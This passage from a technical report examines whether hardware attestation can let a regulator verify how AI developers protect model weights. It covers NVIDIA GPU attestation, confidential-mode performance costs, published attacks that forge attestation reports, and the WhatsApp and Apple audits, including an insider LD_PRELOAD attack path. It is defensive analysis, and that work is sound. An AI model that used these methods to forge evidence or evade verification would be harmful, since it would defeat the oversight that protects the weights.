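| What is measured | The server's firmware, bootloader and kernel, and optionally later files | The VM's initial memory | The VM's initial memory and the components that start after it |
| When | During start-up and afterwards | Once, at launch | At launch for MRTD, and afterwards for the four registers |
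| Who takes the measurements | Software on the server | AMD's security processor | The TDX module at launch, then software in the VM |
| Who signs | The TPM | AMD's security processor | Intel's quoting enclave |
| Who must be trusted | The makers of the TPM and the server, and everyone whose software can read or alter the workload, including the hypervisor | AMD and whoever wrote the software in the VM | Intel and whoever wrote the software in the VM |

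The last row holds only if the processor's protections withstand attack, which the next section examines. A regulator who wants to know what else runs on the same server still needs evidence from the host, such as a TPM quote.

### How an NVIDIA GPU proves its identity

A GPU can only calculate with unencrypted weights, so a TEE that stops at the main processor leaves them exposed as soon as a model runs. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial confidential GPU with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the system together from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. They tested an H100 in a server with AMD SEV-SNP. Attestation works like this:

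1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, code in read-only memory authenticates the next piece of firmware. The GPU combines its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive an attestation key.
3. A verifier program in the confidential VM collects a chain of five certificates. It substitutes its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate in case the driver has supplied a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
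4. The GPU signs a report with 64 records, each containing a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware.
5. The verifier program downloads a reference integrity manifest for each of those versions. This is a list of acceptable hashes that NVIDIA has signed. The program compares the lists with the report.
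6. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to its ready state.

This helps a regulator because NVIDIA, rather than the developer under examination, supplies the reference values. However, NVIDIA also makes the chip, writes its firmware and runs the revocation service, so a mistake or a dishonest employee there could affect several of the checks at once.

The GPU's report does not identify the model or the program that runs it. NVIDIA publishes the manifests in advance for its own firmware and drivers, so they cannot include a hash of every customer's software. Evidence about the model and the program has to come from the confidential VM.

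Confidential mode also blocks most of the host's access to the GPU. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading about 4.2 million positions in the H100's control registers from the host. The share that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94 percent in ordinary mode to 0.02 percent (1,042 positions) in confidential mode. They could not determine what all of these positions do and asked NVIDIA why they remain open. They also found that the GPU and the VM encrypt the contents of their commands but leave much of the surrounding data readable, so the host can follow which operations take place.

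### From Hopper to Blackwell

The H100 does not encrypt its memory and relies on access controls to keep the host out. It also does not protect NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). GPUs that share a large model therefore have to send protected data through the host, which is slower.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs, according to an NVIDIA developer post. It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says it does, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory. But their list of encrypted boundaries omits memory, and NVIDIA's post mentions only NVLink. A regulator concerned about physical probing of the memory should ask NVIDIA whether Blackwell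 encrypts it.

### Joining the CPU and GPU evidence

A verifier needs both the CPU's report, which identifies the VM's software, and the GPU's report, which identifies the GPU. NVIDIA says its Remote Attestation Service checks the GPU's report together with SEV-SNP or TDX measurements. A regulator does not have to use NVIDIA's service. Cohere, for example, uses Intel's attestation service to check the environment in which its models run.

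Two valid reports do not prove that the two chips work together. A developer could run a VM with an unprotected GPU on one server and attach a genuine report from a confidential GPU on another. To prevent this, the VM can combine the evidence before the CPU signs it:

report data = H(nonce || GPU report || VM's public key)

A SHA-512 hash is 512 bits long, the same size as the report data field on AMD and Intel processors. The verifier recomputes the hash from the three items, and a match shows that the VM had this GPU report when it requested its own report.

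That still doesn't show where the VM sends the weights. The VM's driver and the GPU use a standard called SPDM to agree on secret keys for encrypting their traffic. The software in the VM has to check that the GPU in this encrypted session is the one that signed the report, and refuse to load weights onto any other. The verifier can confirm this behavior only if an auditor has examined the software and the VM's measurements match the audited version.

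It is also unclear how much the GPU enforces by itself. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. But on the H100 that Gu and colleagues examined, the driver and the GPU agreed on their keys while the GPU was starting, and the user set the GPU to ready after the check, so software in the VM could skip the check and use the GPU anyway. Unless NVIDIA documents that later GPUs prevent this, an auditor should assume that the VM's software is responsible for enforcing the check.

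### Why the GPU depends on the CPU's TEE

The weights pass through the confidential VM before they reach the GPU, and the VM has full control over the GPU's configuration. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the VM therefore also defeats the GPU's protection. The GPU would still produce valid reports because its firmware would be unchanged. A flaw in SEV-SNP or TDX could therefore expose weights on the GPU even if the GPU itself is secure.

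On Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's TEE, which the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues identifies as a gap. The draft calls for accelerators (GPUs and other AI chips) that can block the host's access on their own. Data would arrive at the accelerator encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt it, so a compromised CPU would not expose the weights.

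A research design from 2024, Ascend-CC, takes this approach and removes the CPU from the trusted computing base. The accelerator controls its own memory, and its firmware attests the sequence of tasks. The sequence matters because an attacker might extract data by combining operations that are each authorised. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and that AI companies have to approach chip makers while a new chip is still being designed. A regulator therefore cannot expect a developer to add them with a software update.

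### Other AI chips

In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (early 2026), the blogger elsiejang1 surveyed the public documentation for the main AI chips. Only NVIDIA's appeared to have confidential computing on the chip itself.

| Chip | Protection on the chip in early 2026 | What could be attested |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Confidential mode | The GPU and the confidential VM |
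| AMD Instinct | No TEE of its own | A confidential VM, to which an AMD extension called SEV-TIO can connect the GPU over an encrypted and authenticated link |
| Google TPU v7 | A root of trust and secure boot, but no memory encryption | A confidential VM on the CPU |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | No memory encryption comparable to NVIDIA's | The software on the host, through AWS's Nitro system |

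A Google representative confirmed at a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and suggested that more demand might lead the company to plan for it. The TPU's secure boot can block unapproved firmware, but it does not by itself give an outsider a signed report to check. A single product release could change these entries, so a regulator should confirm them with each vendor before basing a rule on them.

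These differences matter because large developers use several kinds of chips. Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to add chips from AMD and Broadcom. A developer could present valid evidence from its NVIDIA servers while the same weights were also on chips that can't produce such evidence.

### What confidential mode costs

Developers would resist a requirement that halved their computing capacity, but recent measurements suggest that the loss from confidential mode can be much smaller, at least for inference, the everyday running of a trained model. Asad and Grunseid tested a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs and Intel TDX, with confidential mode on and off and everything else the same. They work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, may have a commercial interest in the technology. NVIDIA's figures come from its own tests on the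 newer B300.

| Workload | Loss of performance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on four B200s | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on eight B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on one B200, tuned software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on one B200, standard software without tuning | 35 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight B200s | 10 to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
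| Inference on a B300 server | 1.0 to 7.5% | NVIDIA (vendor's own figures) |

Software makes such a difference because confidential mode mainly slows communication and barely slows calculations. Each instruction from the CPU to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test that sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, a step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode as in ordinary mode. When the software bundled each step's instructions into one package, the step took only 4 percent longer.

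Training loses more performance because the GPUs constantly exchange results over encrypted NVLink connections. A loss of 10 to 13 percent would lengthen a 90-day training run by roughly nine to thirteen days. Asad and Grunseid didn't test training across several servers, which the largest models require, so the loss for those models is still unknown.

Weights also load into the GPU more slowly than the hardware would otherwise allow, at about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. At that speed, eight GPUs simultaneously loading equal shares of a 400-gigabyte model would need only about five seconds. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation itself takes. NVIDIA describes it as typically a single check at start-up that adds no delay to later requests. A regulator who wanted fresh evidence every hour would have to ask for more than this.

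## Can the owner of the hardware forge the evidence?

The owner can forge the evidence. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published four attacks that produce false reports with valid signatures. Fabricked and Mior work through firmware and software that the server's owner controls, and AMD has released or scheduled fixes for both. TEE.fail and DDRop require opening the server and attaching cheap equipment. The weaknesses they exploit, in how the processor encrypts memory, are much harder to fix.

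### What the chip makers leave out

AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP, meaning the attackers it should withstand, includes a hostile hypervisor and hostile UEFI firmware, but neither AMD nor Intel promises to stop someone who opens the server and attaches equipment to it. After researchers did this in 2025, Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a June 2026 post by an author at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. NVIDIA's GPU reports have the same gap, because the confidential VM that collects them runs on an AMD or Intel processor.

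For a cloud customer, the exclusion is reasonable. The Ritual post describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, which would stop an outsider from tampering with the hardware. But when a regulator examines a developer, that developer may employ the guards. Gloria Z makes a similar point about international treaties, where the audited party holds the chips and, in her view, could extract the keys fairly easily.

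A developer that rents its servers has less opportunity to cheat, because the cloud provider controls the building, the firmware and the hypervisor. The regulator can also question the provider. Neither advantage applies when the developer is its own cloud provider, as Google is.

### The public record of 2025 and 2026

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) recovered a signing key from a fully updated Intel server by observing its memory traffic. *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) used altered firmware to undermine AMD's memory protections during start-up. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) used a small, purpose-built circuit board to make a server keep using outdated data from its memory. *Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, describes another way to undermine the AMD protections during start-up, unrelated to the flaw behind *Fabricked*.

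| | TEE.fail | Fabricked | DDRop | Mior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public since | October 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Platform | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Access needed | Physical access and control of the operating system | Control of the firmware and hypervisor | One brief physical visit, plus control of the firmware and hypervisor | Control of the firmware and hypervisor, plus a device such as a graphics card |
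| Reported equipment cost | Under $1,000 | None reported | $159 in parts | None reported |
| Consequence for attestation | Forged Intel reports, and acceptance of an NVIDIA report from a different computer | Forged AMD reports | Forged Intel TDX reports | Forged AMD reports |
| Vendor response | Intel and AMD consider it out of scope | AMD released firmware | Coordinated disclosure with Intel and AMD | AMD lists firmware from August 2026 and plans a further update for December |
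| Can firmware fix it? | No, according to Intel | Yes | Unclear, because the memory encryption has no check that data is current | Yes, according to AMD's plans |

The table covers Intel and AMD unevenly. TEE.fail extracted a key from an ordinary program inside an AMD confidential VM, but not the key that signs AMD's reports. De Meulemeester and colleagues claim forged evidence only for Intel TDX, although DDRop also interferes with VMs on AMD processors.

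The price of physical attacks has fallen quickly. Earlier work put the cost of equipment for observing memory traffic at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list $159 for their board, excluding development and assembly labour. They have also published the designs. A regulator therefore cannot assume that only intelligence agencies can afford such an attack.

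A host can also expose the weights without forging anything. With Fabricked, a host could wait until a VM had produced a genuine report, then switch on the debugging mode that lets it decrypt the VM's memory. The Mior attack also used debugging mode and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The regulator would then hold an accurate report on a VM whose weights the host could later read.

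TPM quotes depend on physical security too. On many servers the TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, and attackers have reset some of these chips while the rest of the machine kept running. A reset returns the registers to zero, and the owner's software can then fill them with approved measurements. The reset should also raise the restart counter in the quote, so a verifier that compares the counter with the maintenance log can at least notice an unexplained restart.

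### What a copied key is worth

Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that Intel had certified for a particular server. A developer with such a key can forge attestation reports without a TEE. When the regulator's laboratory sends a nonce, the developer can write a report containing the nonce and the measurement of an approved system, then sign it on any computer.

The researchers' forged report passes all four tests from the first section, and Intel's status check doesn't flag it. According to the Ritual post, the report passed with the status "up to date" even though its measurements were nonsense.

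A developer could use one copied key to fake reports from any number of imaginary servers unless the verifier also keeps a list of chips. Intel's quotes include an identifier for the processor, so ten servers with the same identifier would stand out. To fake 1,000 registered servers, the developer would have to extract 1,000 keys. According to the Ritual post, the attack takes about 15 minutes, so extracting them all would take 250 hours of work inside the data centre, which is much harder to hide than an attack on one server.

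A list of chips does not help against Fabricked, Mior or DDRop, because in these attacks the key stays inside a genuine, registered processor, which signs a false measurement.

A copied key also makes earlier reports unreliable. If a regulator learns in September that someone copied a key in March, it can no longer rely on any report signed with that key since March, because nothing in the reports distinguishes the genuine ones from the forgeries.

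### What revocation and minimum versions repair

A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key by publishing a notice that verifiers should no longer accept it. This works only if the manufacturer learns about the theft. Researchers normally report the keys they extract, but a dishonest developer would not.

If the cause is a flaw in firmware, the verifier can reject every report from a version that contains it. The bulletin AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the minimum versions that exclude Fabricked:

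| AMD server processors | Minimum SNP firmware version in the report |
|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 29, and a separate mitigation flag |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 28 |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 |

AMD numbers firmware versions separately for each processor family, so the verifier has to know which processor it is checking. The rule works because AMD ties the signing key to the firmware version.

The weak point is the time before verifiers know they need a new minimum version. The researchers reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD released the first fix on 26 November and published its bulletin on 14 April 2026. For the 139 days between the first fix and the bulletin, verifiers had no public explanation of why they should insist on the fix.

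When the Mior attack became public, even an honest developer might have been unable to install the full fix. AMD lists security firmware dated 12 August 2026, but The Hacker News reported in mid-November that server makers would not receive the accompanying platform firmware until December. Regulators need a rule for such periods, such as treating new attestation reports as provisional and asking for additional physical or network controls.

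Severity scores are a poor basis for that rule. AMD rated Fabricked 5.9 out of 10 and recorded no loss of confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues could read the victim VM's memory. A regulator that acted only on high scores might have ignored a flaw that exposes weights and lets their owner forge reports.

More flaws of this type seem likely. Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, had already forged AMD reports by attacking the same stage of start-up, and Fabricked and Mior followed within about thirteen months. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* attributes Fabricked to AMD's design, which treats the start-up firmware as untrusted but lets it configure the connections through which the security processor reaches memory. The paper describes this configuration, which involves dozens of components, as too complex to test exhaustively.

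### When there is no safe version to require

No minimum version protects against TEE.fail. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption of current processors, so a vulnerable server will keep its good status for as long as Intel supports it. The researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

The weakness came from a trade-off between memory capacity and encryption strength. Intel's earlier TEEs for PCs had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version protects up to a terabyte, which a large model needs, but lacks some of the earlier protections. Chuang and colleagues write that providing those protections at this scale requires further research. Replacing the servers with a newer generation would therefore help only if the manufacturer had changed the encryption.

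The Ritual post describes Intel's partial remedy for stolen keys, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a server's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identity and invalidates statements about the old one. But the owner could still extract the new key the next day, and the operator who signs the statement would often be the developer itself. The scheme would be more useful to a regulator if an independent inspector witnessed the reset and signed the statement instead. Intel had not released the necessary tools by June 2026, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

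### The manufacturer's own keys

Someone who controlled a manufacturer's certificate keys would need none of these attacks, because they could vouch for any measurement. Checking certificates against a list of registered chips would expose one issued for a chip that doesn't exist, but not one issued in the name of a registered chip.

The seriousness of this risk depends on the regulator. A US agency that examines a US developer has little reason to expect Intel to commit fraud for a customer. A foreign government has to consider that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, subject to American orders. Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable under a treaty. The Ritual post suggests that the US government could force a chip maker to hand over keys for individual processors, but calls this speculative.

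A regulator could require evidence signed by devices from two manufacturers, for example a TPM from one and a processor from another. To forge it, someone would then need both manufacturers to cooperate, or a way to attack both devices. This helps less against the server's owner, who has physical access to both devices.

Publishing chip designs would let outsiders search for errors and hidden functions. OpenTitan and Caliptra already do this for security components, and some commercial products use such designs. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with TEEs in AI governance is the lack of hardware that outsiders can audit. But a published design wouldn't prove that the factory had followed it, or that the manufacturer had kept its certificate keys safe.

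### How a regulator could raise the cost

A developer that knowingly submitted forged reports could be prosecuted for fraud, whereas one with an outdated server might receive a warning. The regulator could strengthen this deterrent by having a named executive sign for the accuracy of the evidence.

The developer would also have to keep everyone involved quiet. A physical attack needs people to obtain the equipment, get it past the guards and install it. The Ritual post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, on the commercial danger of betraying customers: "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". A firmware attack is easier to keep secret, because a single engineer with enough access might be able to carry it out. But if the regulator asks for new evidence every week, the deception has to continue for years while staff come and go.

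Physical checks can make cheating harder still, though each has a gap:

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Using a key copied from an unregistered server | Keys copied from registered servers, and false measurements signed by registered chips |
| Witnessed installation | Adding equipment before the server enters service | Equipment that someone adds later |
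| Tamper seals | Opening a server unnoticed | Attacks through firmware |
| Hardware inspection | Leaving equipment in place | Equipment that someone removes before the inspection |

A developer could copy a server's key before registering the chip, so the inspector should watch the installation from the moment the server arrives, check the memory modules, and seal the case before leaving. On Intel machines, a factory reset during the visit could also make earlier copies of the key useless, as long as the verifier accepts only the new identity.

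DDRop makes inspection harder. Older equipment was bulky and slowed the memory, so inspectors could notice it. The new board is compact, works at the memory's normal speed and takes only minutes to install. Inspectors would have to examine the memory slots directly, and a technician who replaced a faulty module would need a witness, or a new seal afterwards.

Such visits take time. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of companies that use TEEs, already sends human witnesses to confirm which provider controls a particular processor. According to the Ritual post, checking every processor this way does not scale. A regulator could start with the servers that hold the main copies of the weights and inspect a random sample of the others.

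### Careless, dishonest or infiltrated

A careless developer isn't trying to forge anything, so its valid reports are good evidence that genuine hardware signed them. The likely problem is old firmware, which can be revealed by checking the reports against minimum versions. Routine requests would be enough, without seals or witnesses, and could find servers that the developer forgot to update after the Fabricked bulletin.

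A dishonest developer controls the firmware and the hypervisor, and it can open its own servers and easily afford the equipment to tamper with them. A valid signature therefore gives the regulator little protection unless independent inspectors also control physical access, and even then the developer might find an unpublished firmware flaw. The developer may still prefer not to forge evidence, since it could leave a server off the list it gives the regulator. The threat of prosecution and the chance that an employee will talk probably deter such a developer more than the cryptography does.

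An outside state that has taken over an honest developer's machines is harder to deter. Courts in the developer's country may have no power over it, and its personnel have little reason to confess. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways to get the brief physical access that DDRop needs. A state that already controls the hypervisor and firmware could use a flaw like Mior without sending anyone to the data centre. The regulator and the developer would then both trust the reports while the state copied the weights.

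In this case, though, the developer wants the safeguards to work. It can keep its own list of chips, investigate broken seals and install updates without waiting for an order.

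## Does a matching measurement mean the system is configured securely?

A matching measurement shows only that a server started software whose hash someone had approved, not that the system is configured securely. The approved software may protect the weights badly, and the server may also read settings that nobody measures. Both problems can occur even if the hardware has not been compromised and its owner has forged nothing.

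### From the hash to a claim about security

Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that only one program on a storage server can read the decrypted weights, and that this program never sends them to an unapproved machine. The server's report contains a 384-bit hash. To get from the hash to the claim, the auditor needs three links:

| Link | How the auditor can establish it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
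| From the hash to the binary, the files that the machine runs | Hash the released files and compare | The server also uses files or settings outside the hash |
| From the binary to the source code | Rebuild the binary, or rely on a trusted builder | Someone adds code during the build |
| From the source code to the claim | Review and test the code | The reviewers miss a flaw |

A compiler turns source code, the text that programmers write, into a binary. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different binaries, because details such as the time or a folder name end up in the file. For a reproducible build, the developer removes these differences and fixes the exact version of every tool and library by its hash. An auditor can then compile the source independently and get an identical binary. A malicious compiler could still go undetected, because the auditor would use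 the same compiler and reproduce whatever it inserted.

Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is not yet the norm and could be especially hard for AI inference software, which is complex and often closed-source. A common alternative is a trusted builder, a service such as GitHub Actions that compiles the source and signs a statement linking it to the binary. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework sets requirements for secure builds. The regulator has to trust whoever runs the build service, so a service that the developer runs adds little independent evidence.

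A very small change during the build can enable an attack. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an audit of a service that runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside AMD confidential VMs. Meta's developers compiled the VM's start-up firmware by hand and kept it in internal storage. An engineer with access to that storage could have substituted firmware that compared only the first 4 bytes of each start-up file's hash instead of all 32. Four bytes have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer could try variations of a malicious file until one matched. The altered firmware would have passed normal tests, and Meta would have approved its measurement as part of a legitimate update.

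Meta has since moved to automated builds and now records the versions and hashes of outside components. Hess and colleagues think this improves Meta's own assurance. But the VM images were still not fully reproducible, so outsiders could not verify them from the source code alone. The auditors also recommended that two engineers from independent teams approve each new measurement, which a regulator could ask of any developer.

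The last link depends on people reading and testing code, which they can do better when there is less of it. Gloria Z describes purpose-built images that contain just the kernel, a start-up program and the application, with no remote login, command shell or package manager. On a storage server, leaving these out would also remove some of the tools a thief might use to find and copy the weights.

### Public logs of approved releases

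A developer could show reviewers one release and run another. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public list of the hashes of approved releases, and the developer can add entries but not delete them. If the verifier accepts only measurements on the list, the developer can't get a malicious release accepted without adding an entry that reviewers can find.

A log can use the extend rule that TPM registers follow, which makes its latest digest depend on every earlier entry. Two reviewers with the same latest digest can then be confident that they have seen the same history. Cloudflare, which maintained WhatsApp's log, instead signed a numbered list whose entries were not linked. It could have shown one reviewer one hash for entry 500 and later shown another reviewer a different one. They would have had to compare every entry to notice. Meta replied that such a deception would require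 two companies to cooperate and that future versions would allow cryptographic verification.

A log also exposes malicious software only after the developer has approved it. Hess and colleagues applied a standard of "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may be present as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. The risk of discovery may deter a company that depends on its users' trust. But nobody can recall stolen weights, so a regulator would want reviewers to examine each release before the servers accept it.

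A log doesn't need to contain more than hashes. WhatsApp's log includes hashes of model files and prompts whose contents only contracted reviewers may see. A later section covers how much a developer can keep secret this way.

### Two servers with the same measurement

Suppose a developer has two storage servers, A and B, that run the same approved software. When an employee tries to copy a file of weights, the storage program looks up the employee's name in a database. It finds the database's address in a settings file that nobody measures. On server A, the file points to the production database, which lists 12 engineers. On server B, it points to a forgotten test database with a rule that admits all 4,000 employees.

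| | Server A | Server B | In the measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, kernel and storage program | Approved version | Approved version | Yes |
| Database address | Production database | Test database | No |
| People who can copy the weights | 12 | 4,000 | No |

Both servers return the same measurement, so the regulator would receive two identical passing results. The auditor may find nothing wrong with the storage program's source code either, since the program correctly refuses anyone who isn't authorized in the database.

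Measuring the settings file would reveal the difference, because server B's file would have an unexpected hash. But that measurement would not cover the contents of the database, so if an administrator later added the same rule to the production database, both servers would admit everyone and still pass.

Gloria Z calls the underlying requirement "measurement completeness", which for AI inference means that the measurement must cover every component that influences the model's behaviour. She considers gaps in coverage perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, because an attacker can exploit them without breaking any cryptography. For a storage server, an auditor would list everything that can affect who can read the weights, then check how the developer controls each item.

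### Which settings the measurement can include

Settings that change only with a new software release are the easiest to measure. The developer can compile kernel options into the kernel, so that the kernel's hash covers them, or put them on a measured command line.

Linux can check the system disk with a feature called dm-verity. It divides the disk into small blocks, hashes each one, then hashes groups of those hashes, repeating until a single root hash remains. The developer puts the root hash on the measured command line, and the kernel uses it to check each block it reads. A 32-byte value can therefore cover a disk of any size, but only if nobody writes to the disk. Files that must change need another method, such as the IMA measurements described earlier.

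A configuration file can work in a similar way. According to Gloria Z., Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI inference, commits to its configuration file on the command line. A small program runs first in the VM and enforces the file's requirements.

An access list changes too often to measure directly. If the list of 12 engineers changed twice a week, the verifier would need about 100 new reference values a year just to keep up with it. The developer can instead measure the rules for accepting a list. For example, the storage program could contain the public keys of two security officers and accept a list only if both officers have signed it, it has at most 20 names, and it is less than 24 hours old. The age limit stops someone from reusing an old list that still includes a former employee.

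| Setting | When it changes | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel options | With a release | Measure the command line |
| Programs and system files | With a release | Measure the root hash of a read-only disk |
| Service settings, such as open network ports | Occasionally | Measure the configuration file's hash |
| Access list | Several times a week | Measure the program that checks signatures, length and age |
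| Server name, network address and certificates | From server to server | Measure the program that checks their format |

With these rules in place, server B would refuse the test database's list of 4,000 people. The regulator would know that any accepted list has at most 20 names, without learning whose they are. It would still have to rely on the two officers to choose the right people, and one of the names could be an account that a whole team shares.

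### What the WhatsApp audit found

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before its launch. Six consultants spent a total of 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code and the running machines. They treated Meta's staff as possible attackers, which makes the audit a useful precedent for a regulator. They did not attempt physical attacks or review firmware from AMD and NVIDIA.

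Hess and colleagues reported 28 problems, eight of them of high severity. Two of those eight came directly from unmeasured inputs. The first was a virtual disk on which the host supplied details such as network addresses and certificates. An insider could have used it like this:

1. The insider adds a line to a settings file on the disk. The line sets LD_PRELOAD, a Linux variable that makes a program load a chosen library before anything else.
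2. The insider puts a malicious library on the same disk, under a name that makes it look like one of the transparency log's proofs. The VM copies all files with names of that kind.
3. The VM starts with its normal measurement, because the measurement does not cover the disk.
4. A service in the VM loads the library, which replaces the main program with a version that records users' messages.
5. A user's phone checks the attestation report, finds nothing wrong and sends its messages.

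Meta left the disk unmeasured and restricted what the VM would accept from it. The settings file can now contain only a fixed set of variables, and each value can have at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. The measured image has to include the check that enforces these limits, since an insider could otherwise remove it.

The second input was the ACPI tables, in which the hypervisor describes the VM's hardware. These tables can contain small programs that the kernel runs as it starts. The auditors supplied a table for an invented device and used it to write a value of their choice into the VM's protected memory without changing the launch measurement. In this case, Meta extended the measurement. New start-up firmware compares the tables with an expected hash, and the launch measurement covers that hash.

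Several other flaws affected how the system checked its evidence:

| Flaw | Severity | What an insider could have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones accepted the firmware version in the report without comparing it with AMD's certificate | High | Present old, vulnerable firmware as up to date | Fixed |
| Phones accepted approvals from test logs | High | Approve a malicious image in a log that nobody monitored | Fixed |
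| The VM switched on the GPU's confidential mode but did not check its attestation | High | Connect a device that imitated a confidential GPU and recorded the data | Fixed |
| The VM started its main service even after the check on model files and prompts had failed | Low | Supply altered files | Fixed |
| The hash of a folder of model files left out the file names | Low | Rename the files so that the VM loaded the wrong one as the model | Not fixed |

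In the fourth flaw, the measured image contained a check that ran and reported an error, but the service started anyway. A source code reviewer who only confirmed that the check existed would have missed the problem.

The last flaw was that WhatsApp's hash covered the contents of every file but not the file names. It combined the contents in alphabetical order of the names, so renaming files without changing their order left the hash the same. An insider could therefore have published a folder with a malicious file whose name the VM ignored, then renamed the files in this way so that the VM loaded the malicious one. Meta replied that these files could not carry unmeasured code into the VM. The audit report's summary counts the flaw as resolved, but its fix review lists it as unresolved.

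Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems before the launch and partly fixed four, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The eight left unfixed were of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits blames mistakes in implementation and deployment rather than the idea of a TEE, and expects the same mistakes in other systems. A developer that stores weights in confidential VMs could easily make them too, since it would use the same processors and also need unmeasured, server-specific settings.

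Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, which means supplying bad inputs on purpose. A regulator's laboratory could do this by changing one input at a time on a copy of a storage server. After each change, the server should either reject the input or return a different measurement. If the server accepts a harmful change and returns its usual measurement, the laboratory has found a gap.

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a second assessment of the same WhatsApp service, which took 115 person-days. Together with the 12 engineer-weeks, that makes about 175 working days of outside review for one service. A regulator could not repeat that effort for every weekly update, so reviewers would have to focus on what had changed since the last full examination.

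### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has gone further than most companies in letting outsiders inspect measured software. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, on servers meant to keep users' data private even from Apple. Before the launch, Apple promised to publish the software images of every production build and record them in a transparency log (quoted in Willison, 2024). Users' devices would send data only to servers that attested to running software listed in that log.

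In October 2024 Apple released a research environment that runs PCC software on an ordinary Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes what researchers can do with it:

| What researchers can do | What limits the check |
|---|---|
| Download the binaries of each release | Apple has published source code for only some components |
| Check that the log is consistent | A consistent log does not show that anyone has examined the releases |
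| Start a release in a virtual machine, modify it and debug it | Apple adapted the start-up process and the kernel for virtual machines |
| Send requests to demonstration models | The test shows nothing about the models that Apple's servers run |

Apple's published source code includes CloudAttestation and Thimble, according to The Hacker News' *Cloud AI Security* (2024). For components without published source, researchers have to work out what a program does from its binary. This is slow, but they study the exact file the servers run, so they need no proof of how Apple built it.

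Researchers with a Mac cannot check how Apple installs and guards its Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple commissioned a conventional audit of part of this process, in which an independent auditor examined whether the company's controls over the system that provisions these servers had worked throughout a given period. So even the most open system of this kind combines attestation with an auditor's opinion.

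Software can still have flaws after public inspection. In July 2026, 21 months after Apple released the research tools, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) announced that a researcher had received $150,000 for a flaw in PCC. The flaw was a path traversal, in which a specially written file path leads a program to a file outside the intended folder. A correct measurement of the affected software would not have revealed it.

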